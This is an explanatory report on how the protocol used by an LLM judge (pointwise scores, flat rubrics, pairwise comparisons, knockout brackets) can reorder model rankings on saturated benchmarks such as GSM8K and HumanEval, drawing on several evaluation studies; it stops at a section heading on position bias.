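# How the LLM-judge protocol changes model rankings on reasoning benchmarks

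## Benchmarks with answer keys and why judges are used on them

Researchers compare large language models by giving them the same set of questions, called a benchmark, and ranking them by score on a leaderboard. Sometimes another language model grades the answers, and changing its instructions can reorder the leaderboard even when the answers stay the same. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) stored eight models' answers to 150 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and had one language model grade them in several ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first when the grader scored each answer alone against a fixed rubric, and seventh when the grader compared every pair of answers.

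A candidate model is a model whose answers are being graded, and an LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare those answers. Grading GSM8K's arithmetic doesn't require a judge, because the benchmark comes with an answer key and a few lines of code can check a model's final number against it. Much the same is true of the other three benchmarks in the study, HumanEval, MMLU and BFCL. Each benchmark has a native metric, which is its own automatic score.

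### What the four benchmarks ask

HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its 164 problems by hand because their models had trained on a large share of the code on GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. In one problem, the model must write a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the model's function on known inputs and check the outputs. A function counts as correct if it passes all of its tests, even if the code is clumsy.

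The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. To estimate it, a tester draws n attempts, counts the c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random, all come from the failures. The tester then averages over the problems. For k = 1 the expression shrinks to c/n, so pass@1, the version that leaderboards usually print, is simply the share of programs that pass.

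GSM8K holds about 8,500 word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had human writers compose problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a short one: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72. The benchmark's native metric compares only the final number with the key. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. They also estimated that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

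MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected its 14,079 test questions from practice exams and similar material that was free online. A sample item asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23; the right choice is B, 76. The benchmark's own metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered with the right letter, and blind guessing earns about 25%. In the original procedure, the testers recorded which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so the model did not have to write a sentence.

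*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of function calling, in which a model responds to a user's request by writing a call to external software with the right inputs in the right places. The benchmark uses functions that experts curated and users contributed, and it includes cases in which the model should abstain. In one item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version for the Inspect testing software, a user describes a dice game, and the model passes if it correctly calls the function calc_binomial_probability.

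Checking such a call is harder than matching a number because the same call can be written in several ways. BFCL's main method parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a breakdown of the code into its parts. According to *APIGen* (2024), the method then checks the function's name, the required parameters and the type of each value, while a separate check runs the call to see whether it works. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) adds that the tree comparison is strict about types but, unlike plain text matching, allows differences in argument order and formatting.

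People often group all four as reasoning benchmarks. The label fits GSM8K best and HumanEval fairly well. MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure what a model has picked up in pretraining, and a model can do well on much of it by remembering. BFCL tests tool use, and the hard part may be reading a function's documentation closely. The difference matters when a judge grades the answers, because it can follow a chain of arithmetic but has very little to follow in a bare letter or a one-line function call.

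### When the native metric stops separating models

In 2021 OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The eight candidate models that Chen, Wu and colleagues ranked on it score between 96.3% and 100%. Scores this close to the maximum barely separate the strongest models, a condition called saturation.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation more strictly, with two conditions. The top models' scores must be so close that chance could explain the differences, and they must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still score clearly higher. Stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so the study uses the best score so far as a stand-in. LiveBench,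 a regularly updated benchmark, is among the most saturated in the study, although the leading models score only about 79%.

To measure saturation, the study divides the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the gap's standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary with a different draw of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as R grows. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high. The sample included HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU but not BFCL.

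In the SEAL experiment, first and fifth place on GSM8K scored 97.8% and 96.7%. With 1,000 test problems, this gap of 1.1 percentage points gives an index of about 0.93. The index is this high largely because Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which makes the noise look much larger. They did this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the comparison. With the full 1,000, the index drops to about 0.10. In their own sensitivity check, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same under the two settings, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same band, so the count of 29 is uncertain. The GSM8K tie is more certain, because even with the ordinary standard error, first and fifth place would need to be about 1.4 points apart to count as different at the usual 95% level.

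Not every pool in the SEAL experiment is equally tight. These are the subsets that Chen, Wu and colleagues used, with the highest and lowest native score among the eight candidate models on each:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Native metric | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 162 | pass@1 | 100% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 150 | numeric exact match | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| MMLU | 110 | multiple-choice accuracy | 94.5% | 71.0% |
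| BFCL (version 2) | 100 | success rate | 86.7% | 65.3% |

On MMLU, the top five models score within 1.5 points of each other, and the last model is far behind. On BFCL, the first and last models are 21 points apart, which is more than three standard errors even with only 100 tasks. BFCL is therefore hardly saturated for these models, and when a judge reverses the native order of two of them, the native scores may have reflected a real difference rather than a tie.

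In the 60-benchmark study, larger tests were less saturated, and older tests tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference, though only four of the benchmarks did so. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend making tests larger or harder, refreshing them regularly, and using several complementary metrics instead of a single score. Most of this is expensive because people have to design, check and maintain the new tasks, then run every model again. Regrading is appealing because the tasks and answers already exist, so only the grading has to change.

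Regrading can help only if the native metric misses something, and sometimes it does. One HumanEval problem requires a function to check that its three inputs are whole numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues found failure modes in this problem that a generic criterion had left unresolved, such as a program not checking all three inputs or accepting the decimal value 3.0. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes more generally that scores from running code depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests.

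But a tie can also be real. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not a defect when models have mastered the benchmark's task. If eight models all correctly answer that Natalia sold 72 clips, perhaps only their explanations are left to rank, and a judge told to rank the models may produce an order anyway.

### Where LLM judges came from

LLM judging developed on questions that have no answer key. A script cannot grade advice or a short story, and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) did much to establish the method. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, and Chatbot Arena is a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The judge was meant to stand in for these people, so its preferences could be checked against theirs.

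A judge can be used in two ways on a benchmark with an answer key. It can replace the parser and apply the key itself. *UniACE* (2026), for instance, prompts the judge to follow BFCL's own matching rules, shows it the correct calls and allows only a score of 0 or 1. If such a judge disagrees with the native metric, one of them is presumably wrong. A judge can also look for differences in quality among answers that the key treats as equal, as it does in the work of Chen, Wu and colleagues. This second use introduces standards that were never part of the benchmark, and they have no support from human raters' votes unless someone collects those votes.

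### The five parts of a judging protocol

A judging protocol is everything that determines how a judge produces verdicts and how those verdicts become a ranking. Separating it into five parts is useful because a study can change one of them while appearing to change only "the judge".

The first part of the protocol is what the judge is shown, which can be one, two or all of the answers, plus anything the prompt includes with them. In the SEAL experiment, the template for comparing two answers has no slot for the answer key, so the judge must work out whether 72 is right. The template also has a slot for a model identifier next to each answer, which could reveal which model wrote it.

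Depending on the prompt, the judge scores an answer, chooses between two answers or ranks all of them, and may or may not be allowed to declare a tie. With the template just mentioned, the judge votes "left", "right" or "tie" on each criterion separately and gives a degree of confidence for each vote.

Chen, Wu and colleagues list correctness, soundness of reasoning, completeness and clarity as the criteria for GSM8K, and goal achievement, factual accuracy, helpfulness, safety and style for MMLU. The native metric covers only the correctness of the final answer, so a judge that applies the MMLU criteria is grading text that has no effect on a multiple-choice score.

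The fourth is the schedule of comparisons, meaning which answers the judge sees together and how often. With eight candidate models, a judge that reads each answer alone needs eight calls per task, and one that compares every pair needs 28. A knockout tournament needs only seven matches but never compares most pairs directly.

The last part of the protocol is the aggregation rule, which turns thousands of verdicts into one ranking. Changing the rule can change the ranking even when every verdict stays the same. For example, a model that narrowly beats its rivals on most tasks but fails badly on a few may rank first by number of wins and lower by average score.

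Four protocols recur in the research on judges. In pointwise grading, the judge scores each answer without seeing the others. Flat-rubric grading, in this report, is pointwise grading in which the judge applies one fixed list of criteria in the same way to every answer. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie; full pairwise judging does this for every pair of candidate models on every task. In listwise judging, the judge sees all the answers in one prompt and ranks them.

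Switching from plain pointwise grading to a flat rubric mainly changes the criteria. Full pairwise judging differs from a flat rubric in the answers the judge sees, the question it is asked, the schedule and the aggregation, so GPT-5's drop from first to seventh on GSM8K is not enough to show which difference caused it.

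## Scoring one answer at a time: pointwise grading and flat rubrics

### A pointwise call, step by step

Suppose a candidate model answers the problem about Natalia's clips with "48 / 2 = 24 clips in May, and 48 + 24 = 72." In pointwise grading, a script puts this answer into a prompt for the judge, without any other candidate's answer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, in which the judge must write feedback and then a whole number from 1 to 5. The prompt describes the kind of answer that deserves each number, then gives the question and the answer. It may also contain a reference answer, a model solution labelled with the score it would earn.

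The judge might reply that the arithmetic is correct and clearly laid out, and end with a score of 5. The script then looks for the score after a fixed marker that the judge was told to use. Judges sometimes don't follow the format, so the tester also needs a rule for replies without a usable score, such as querying the judge again.

Once the script has a score for every task, it averages them. For a candidate model m, with T tasks and a scale from 1 to K, the average is

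S(m) = (1/T) × Σ (s(m, t) − 1) / (K − 1),

where s(m, t) is the judge's score for the model's answer to task t. Subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 puts the result between 0 and 1. The leaderboard is the list of candidates sorted by S.

Pointwise grading is easy to extend. Adding a ninth candidate to a 150-task benchmark takes 150 new calls and leaves the other eight scores unchanged. But the judge has to apply the same standard in more than a thousand separate calls, and no call includes a second answer that might reveal a small difference.

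### Why strong models bunch together

A five-point scale leaves little room to separate strong answers. If a correct and clear solution to the clips problem earns a 5, a slightly better one also earns a 5. Judges also tend to use only part of the scale. In the tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers, while Mistral Small gave 4s more often than human graders did. Asking for decimals may not help. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on software for rubric-based grading, cites earlier evidence that judges can still return tied whole numbers.

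This causes score compression, in which the averages of strong models fall into a narrow band and very small differences determine their order. For example, if four hypothetical models each scored 5 on nearly all of 150 tasks and 4 on the rest, their averages would all be just under 5.

| Candidate | Fives | Fours | Average (0 to 1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 147 | 3 | 0.995 | 1 |
| B | 146 | 4 | 0.993 | 2 |
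| C | 145 | 5 | 0.992 | 3 |
| D | 144 | 6 | 0.990 | 4 |

One 4 in place of a 5 lowers a candidate's score by 0.25/150, or about 0.0017, which is enough to lose a rank. A leads D by 0.005. If their 4s fall on different tasks, the standard error of this difference is also about 0.005, so chance in which tasks the benchmark includes could account for the whole lead.

The fixed-rubric scores that Chen, Wu and colleagues report for GSM8K look much like this. Seven of the eight candidates score between 0.989 and 0.995, and the eighth scores 0.834. Without the rubric, the same seven scored between 0.918 and 0.940, so the rubric narrowed their range from 0.022 to 0.006. GPT-5 ranks first by less than 0.001, since Gemini 3 Flash's score also rounds to 0.995. If the scores are plain averages over the 150 problems, giving one GPT-5 answer zero instead of full marks would have lowered its score by 0.0067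 and put it at or near the bottom of the seven.

### One number or a distribution

Some of the lost detail remains in the judge's output probabilities. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each score it could write. The usual method keeps only the most likely score, the mode of the distribution. The alternative is to take the mean, weighting each possible score by its probability.

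Suppose the judge puts 55% probability on a 5 and 45% on a 4 for one answer, and 90% on a 5 and 10% on a 4 for another. If each answer's score is the mode, both get a 5 and tie. If it is the mean, they get 4.55 and 4.90, and the second answer wins.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings, mean and mode, on pairs of answers with the better one already labelled. A method earned one point for picking the better answer and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine four judges, five test sets, three ways of asking, and prompts with and without written reasoning. Only one of the three ways of asking is pointwise, so only a third of the cases are. The pointwise gains were still sizeable. On the RewardBench test collection, without written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy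 rose from 84.0% with the mode to 88.0% with the mean, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties explain much of the difference. On a nine-point scale, the modes tied for 17% of the pairs with GPT-4o as judge and for 35% with Llama. In those tied pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama. A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. When the scale had 99 points instead of nine, Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%.

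Writing out reasoning before the score narrows the judge's score distribution, presumably because the judge commits to one line of argument and the score follows from it. For pointwise scoring on RewardBench, leaving the reasoning out raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 percentage points on average, and that of the mode by only 1.4. The mean was also more accurate without written reasoning in RewardBench's reasoning section, at 88.0% against 87.0% for GPT-4o and 81.9% against 70.2% for Llama, even though working through the problem might be expected to help the judge with mathematics and code.

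A tester who sees only the judge's text can't compute the mean score directly, but can estimate it by asking several times with some randomness and averaging the replies. This helped one of the six judges in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026). With more randomness, the correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's averaged scores and human ratings of short stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31. The correlations for the other five judges barely changed.

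### What makes a rubric flat

A flat rubric keeps the scale and the weights the same for every answer, as well as the list of criteria. If criterion c has weight w(c) and the answer earns v(c) on it, between 0 and 1, the score is

score = Σ w(c) × v(c) / Σ w(c).

If a rubric gives correctness a weight of 3, sound reasoning 2 and clarity 1, an answer that is correct and clear but badly reasoned gets (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. Some testers compute the score this way, while others show the judge the rubric and have it produce the final score.

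The rubric is flat because nothing in it depends on the task, the candidate or earlier verdicts. For HumanEval, Chen, Wu and colleagues set out six criteria: working as specified, keeping the required interface, handling edge cases, efficiency, readable code and no unwanted side effects. Their fixed-rubric condition uses one extra call to write a rubric, then applies it to all eight candidates on all 162 problems. The same efficiency criterion therefore applies to a program that adds 1 to every element of a list and to one that does something much harder.

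Other kinds of rubric differ in what the judge returns or in when the list changes:

| Kind | What the judge returns | When the list changes |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | one number for overall quality | there may be no list |
| Flat rubric | a score under one fixed list | never |
| Yes/no checklist | pass or fail on each criterion | never, or with each task |
| Task-specific rubric | a score under that task's own list | with each task |
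| Layered or adaptive rubric | verdicts on broad principles and finer items | during grading |

These kinds of rubric overlap. A yes/no checklist can be flat or task-specific, depending on whether the same questions apply to every task. SEAL's method is both layered and adaptive. Its broad principles stay fixed, and after close matches the judge model writes a finer checklist item in response to a separate prompt.

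Splitting a grade into yes/no questions leaves the judge less to interpret. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion. On four graded criteria such as helpfulness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step of the reference label. Factual accuracy was the only yes/no criterion, so the judge may have matched more often because accuracy was easier to grade, not because of the yes/no format.

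### Prosa: the same ranking from three judges

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that rubrics can make judges agree. It is a benchmark of 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, with no answer key. Three judges from different developers (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model) graded replies from sixteen candidate models.

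Each rubric is a checklist of about 13 yes/no criteria for one conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after being given replies from three strong models, including its own. The judge checks a candidate's reply against each criterion, and the candidate's score is the percentage of all criteria that it passes. In the holistic version, the judge uses the checklist as guidance but returns a single number from 1 to 10.

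The study also tested the checklists after removing three kinds of criteria: those that all 16 candidates passed or all failed, those that the two best candidates failed and the worst one passed, and those on which a judge's verdict changed when the researchers repeated the same call. This removed 4,512 of the 12,920 criteria, along with 19 conversations that had no criteria left.

| Scoring method | Same rank in the least-agreeing pair of judges | Average gap between neighbours | Gap from first to last |
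|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 7 of 16 models | 2.24 points | 33.5 points |
| Checklist, unfiltered | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points | 33.3 points |
| Checklist, filtered | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points | 48.9 points |

The rankings changed less than the increase from 7 to 16 suggests. Spearman's rho, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, already averaged 0.986 under holistic scoring, so most of the disagreements were swaps between close neighbours. One swap did affect first place. Under holistic scoring, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges chose GPT-5.2. With filtered checklists, all three chose GPT-5.2.

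The unfiltered result, 14 of 16, is the stronger evidence because Malaquias Junior and colleagues tuned the filters on the same 16 candidates and three judges that they then used to measure agreement. One filter removes criteria because they contradict the overall ranking, which is bound to make that ranking look more solid.

The wider gaps are also less impressive than they look. Criteria that every candidate passes add the same amount to every score, so deleting them only rescales the scores, which widens the gaps without adding any information about the answers. If all the deleted criteria had been of this sort, every gap would have grown by about 54%, which is more than the 47% by which the average gap actually grew.

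Agreement between judges also can't reveal a fault in the checklists, since all three judges use the same ones. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists after seeing its own reply, and it came first. It may well be the best model in the pool, but the three rankings could also have matched because the checklists favoured its style. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human graders to future work.

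### RAND: the simple rubric holds up

A study from RAND, a US policy research organisation, does have human graders, and it is less kind to elaborate rubrics. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric in pointwise grading:

- The single rubric puts the instructions, the scale and the answer into one prompt and asks for one score.
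- Metaprompting has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail before grading starts.
- The list-of-items method checks each required point in a separate call, as a yes/no question, and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using synthetic answers.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to keep revising the instructions until they give fewer errors on synthetic answers.

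The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the whole scale. These are the errors with GPT-4.1 as judge on three of the four test sets. A dash means there is no result.

| Method | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% |
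| List of items | – | – | 14.4% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% |

The single rubric was best or close to best each time, while the more elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation overfits the synthetic answers and that the extra detail from metaprompting can add noise.

The paper's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point cut in error with the single rubric, comes from a comparison with weaker judge models that used the same single-rubric prompts. It therefore mostly shows the value of a better judge. It doesn't measure a gain over the other four methods or over grading without a rubric.

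The results don't flatly contradict Prosa's, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues measured whether judges rank models alike, while Dev and colleagues measured how closely one judge's scores match experts' on individual answers. A judge that marks every answer half a point too high has a large error but still ranks the models perfectly, and a judge with a small average error can put two near-equal models in the wrong order.

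The list-of-items method, which is the most similar to Prosa's checklists, had mixed results. On the biology answers, it lowered the error for the three smaller judges (from 26.3% to 15.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) but raised it slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On a set of DNA-ordering tasks, the single rubric did better. Dev and colleagues think small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. If so, checklists may bring judges closer together mainly by helping the weaker ones.

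### When the overall verdict doesn't follow from the criteria

A judge given a list of criteria may not base its verdict on them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict. The comparison means this isn't pure pointwise grading, but the same question about the rubric applies.

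The researchers tried to predict the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅ with a regression:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error.

If the judge always combines the criteria in the same way, the error should be small. Another version included squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Even so, the criteria left unexplained 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 44.6% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 70.8% with reasoning on and about 90% with it off.

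Some of this may not be noise. Judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question, so a judge that gives more weight to correctness for code and to style for a poem is following instructions. A single set of weights for all 500 questions would leave that variation partly unexplained, but it seems very unlikely to account for 90%.

When Feuer and colleagues ranked the models separately on each of the five criteria, the rankings were also similar, with most pairs correlating above 0.93. The judge probably forms a general impression of each answer and bases all five scores on it. Good models may really be better on every criterion, but the rankings for conciseness and completeness should differ at least sometimes.

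Prosa closes one of these gaps by computing the score from the criteria, so the total always matches them. But the judge's general impression of an answer can still influence how it scores each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore send each criterion to the judge in a separate call. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria separately, the scores changed considerably, but the order of the models did not.

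### Biases in the scoring prompt

A judge that grades one answer at a time can't favour the answer it sees first, but the order in which the possible scores are listed still affects which one it chooses. Xu and colleagues rotated the five score descriptions through ten orders so that each score appeared equally often in each place. A judge with no position bias would then choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even.

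When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and the largest shift in a criterion's average score was 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

A bias that raises every candidate's score equally does not change the ranking. To test whether the order of the score list affects rankings, Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, first using scores from the normal order and then using scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may result from breaking ties, since whole-number scores for four answers often coincide and averages seldom do. The figures also describe single prompts, so a leaderboard that averages over hundreds of them should change less.

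Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the spread of the position bias by about a third. Averaging over randomly ordered lists worked about as well as the balanced rotation. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten.

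A judge's scores also depend on how the rubric labels and orders the score options. When Li and colleagues replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals, 16% to 23% of GPT-4o's scores changed, depending on the labels and the test set. Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores and up to 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B. These changes did not consistently make the judges worse. With the descending list, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on one test set rose from 0.57 to 0.58, which suggests that the usual order is not necessarily the best.

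Reference answers had the largest effect. Adding one labelled with the top score changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores. A change may be a correction in this case, because the reference gives the judge new information, and accuracy with such a reference was among the best. When the reference was labelled 1 to 4, several judges' scores moved towards that label. For GSM8K, a tester could use the worked solution as a top-scored reference, which would also mean the judge did not have to solve the problem.

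### Agreement without separation

Better prompts and stricter criteria can make judges agree more but may still not separate strong models. Suppose eight candidates all answer 72, with sound steps and a clear final line, and so meet all four GSM8K criteria. Three careful judges will agree perfectly on full marks for all eight, which leaves them unranked. A more accurate judge produces more ties here, because some of the differences a careless judge finds are its own mistakes.

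Prosa's candidates were much easier to tell apart. With Sabiá-4 as judge, their scores ranged from 88.6 points for GPT-5.2 to 43.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the top seven models on GSM8K were within 0.6 points of each other on the same scale. On HumanEval, where the fixed-rubric scores were also close together, Spearman's rho between the fixed-rubric ranking and the full pairwise ranking was only 0.10.

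The three judges in Prosa ranked some close pairs in the same order, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which Sabiá-4 scored at 55.0 and 54.5. This shows that the order of those pairs doesn't depend on which of the three does the grading. But all three graded the same replies to the same conversations, so the order might change with a new set of conversations.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested for such differences by having two judges grade three AI research assistants on 65 questions, using 931 weighted yes/no criteria. Both judges put Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third. Google's lead over OpenAI was 7.2 points and statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, but only 3.9 points and not statistically significant with Gemini 3 Flash. In the benchmark's original results, which used an older Claude model as judge, OpenAI's system led Google's by one point, and xAI's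 was again third.

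## Comparing answers with one another: pairwise and listwise judging

Comparing answers is in one respect easier than scoring them, because the judge only has to decide which answer is better, not how good each one is. When comparing two correct solutions to the clips problem, it might notice that one skips a step, even if it would give both a 5.

### A pairwise call, step by step

In pairwise judging, a script puts the question and two candidates' answers into one prompt, numbers the answers 1 and 2, and tells the judge to choose the better one. The judge replies with a number or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Sage, a set of consistency tests that records these three verdicts as 1, −1 and 0. Other prompts have the judge score both answers in the same call, and the answer with the higher score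 wins.

Seeing both answers helps only if the judge is capable enough to use them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it named a winner, compared with 88.0% when it scored each answer separately. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.3% with separate scores to 76.8% when it scored both answers in one call, and to at most 74.2% when it named a winner.

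Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.2% when Wang and colleagues added a tie to the two possible verdicts, and to 70.0% with a five-point scale that also included "much better" and "much worse". But the test data favour prompts without ties, because every pair had a labelled winner and a tie could earn only half a point. On a benchmark where many answers are equally good, a tie would often be the right verdict, and a judge without that option would have to pick a winner anyway.

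Judges may also favour an answer because of its position, so testers often run each pair twice and swap the answers the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common rule that accepts the winner if the two verdicts agree and records a tie if they don't.

This rule ignores how strong each preference was. If the judge gives a solution a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the two verdicts conflict and the rule records a tie. The average probability is 65%, which still favours that solution. With Llama as judge and ties allowed, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1% accuracy on RewardBench, while choosing a verdict for each order and then combining them gave 56.7%.

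### Three schedules

With N candidate models, each model has N − 1 possible opponents. Multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

N(N − 1)/2.

Judging every pair of eight models takes 8 × 7/2 = 28 calls per task, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. Over the 162 HumanEval problems, that is 4,536 or 9,072 calls. Chen, Wu and colleagues budget 28 calls per task for full pairwise judging, which is enough for only one order of each pair.

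Doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so many leaderboards compare only some of the pairs. One option is to compare every model with the same baseline. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and ranks models by how often they beat it. Another option is a bracket, or knockout tournament. Each match eliminates one model, so finding a winner among N models takes N − 1 matches.

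| Schedule | Pairs per task | Eight models, one order | Eight models, both orders | Pairs never compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 | 0 |
| One fixed baseline from the pool | N − 1 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Bracket | N − 1 | 7 | 14 | 21 |

With eight models, the fixed-baseline and bracket schedules leave out the same number of pairs, but different ones. With a fixed baseline, the judge never compares the other seven models with one another, so their order depends entirely on how each does against the baseline. In a bracket, the judge usually compares the strongest models with other strong models in later rounds, but it compares half of the models only once.

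*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) proposes a schedule between these extremes for adding a model to an existing leaderboard. After each comparison, the method updates the new model's estimated strength and picks an opponent of similar strength for the next one, much like a binary search. With 20 models on the leaderboard, the new model faces five opponents instead of 19.

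### How an early error spreads through a bracket

*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) describes a simple knockout bracket. A script pairs the answers at random, the judge scores both answers in each pair, and the answer with the higher score advances. If the number of answers is odd, one advances without a match. Each answer's final score is the average of all the scores it received, so an answer that loses in the first round has only one score.

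In a knockout tournament, the draw can distort the ranking even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose eight models, labelled A to H from best to worst, are drawn in the first round as A–D, B–E, C–F and G–H. If every verdict is correct, G, the second-worst model, reaches the semi-finals by beating H and so finishes ahead of D, the fourth-best, which loses to A in the first round.

A wrong verdict does more damage. If the judge mistakenly prefers D to A, then A, the best model, has no later match in which to recover and finishes fifth or lower. D then loses to B in the semi-final, and B wins the tournament. With full pairwise judging, the same mistake would leave A and B tied for first, each with six wins out of seven.

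In a single-elimination tournament of eight models, the best model must win three matches in a row. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the best model wins the tournament about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Random judging errors affect a leaderboard less than a single tournament because each task has its own bracket, and the errors partly cancel out over many tasks. Chen, Wu and colleagues also use a quick listwise ranking to spread the likely strong answers across the bracket, then order answers eliminated in the same round by their voting margins. But if the judge is consistently biased against a model's style, that model can still lose early in every bracket.

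Sandan and colleagues tested their method on university exam answers and translations, with three Llama models as judges. The average correlation with expert scores rose from 0.405 for separate grading to 0.475 for a bracket that judged each pair in both orders. But on translations, the largest judge's correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268.

Extra matches also had mixed effects. On the exams, the correlation was 0.48 for first-round losers and 0.56 for answers that advanced. On translations, it was 0.23 for first-round losers and 0.15 for answers that advanced. Sandan and colleagues suggest that comparisons help with difficult material and add noise on simpler tasks. The two groups also differ in quality, so the number of matches may not be the only reason their correlations differ.

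### Position bias in pairwise verdicts

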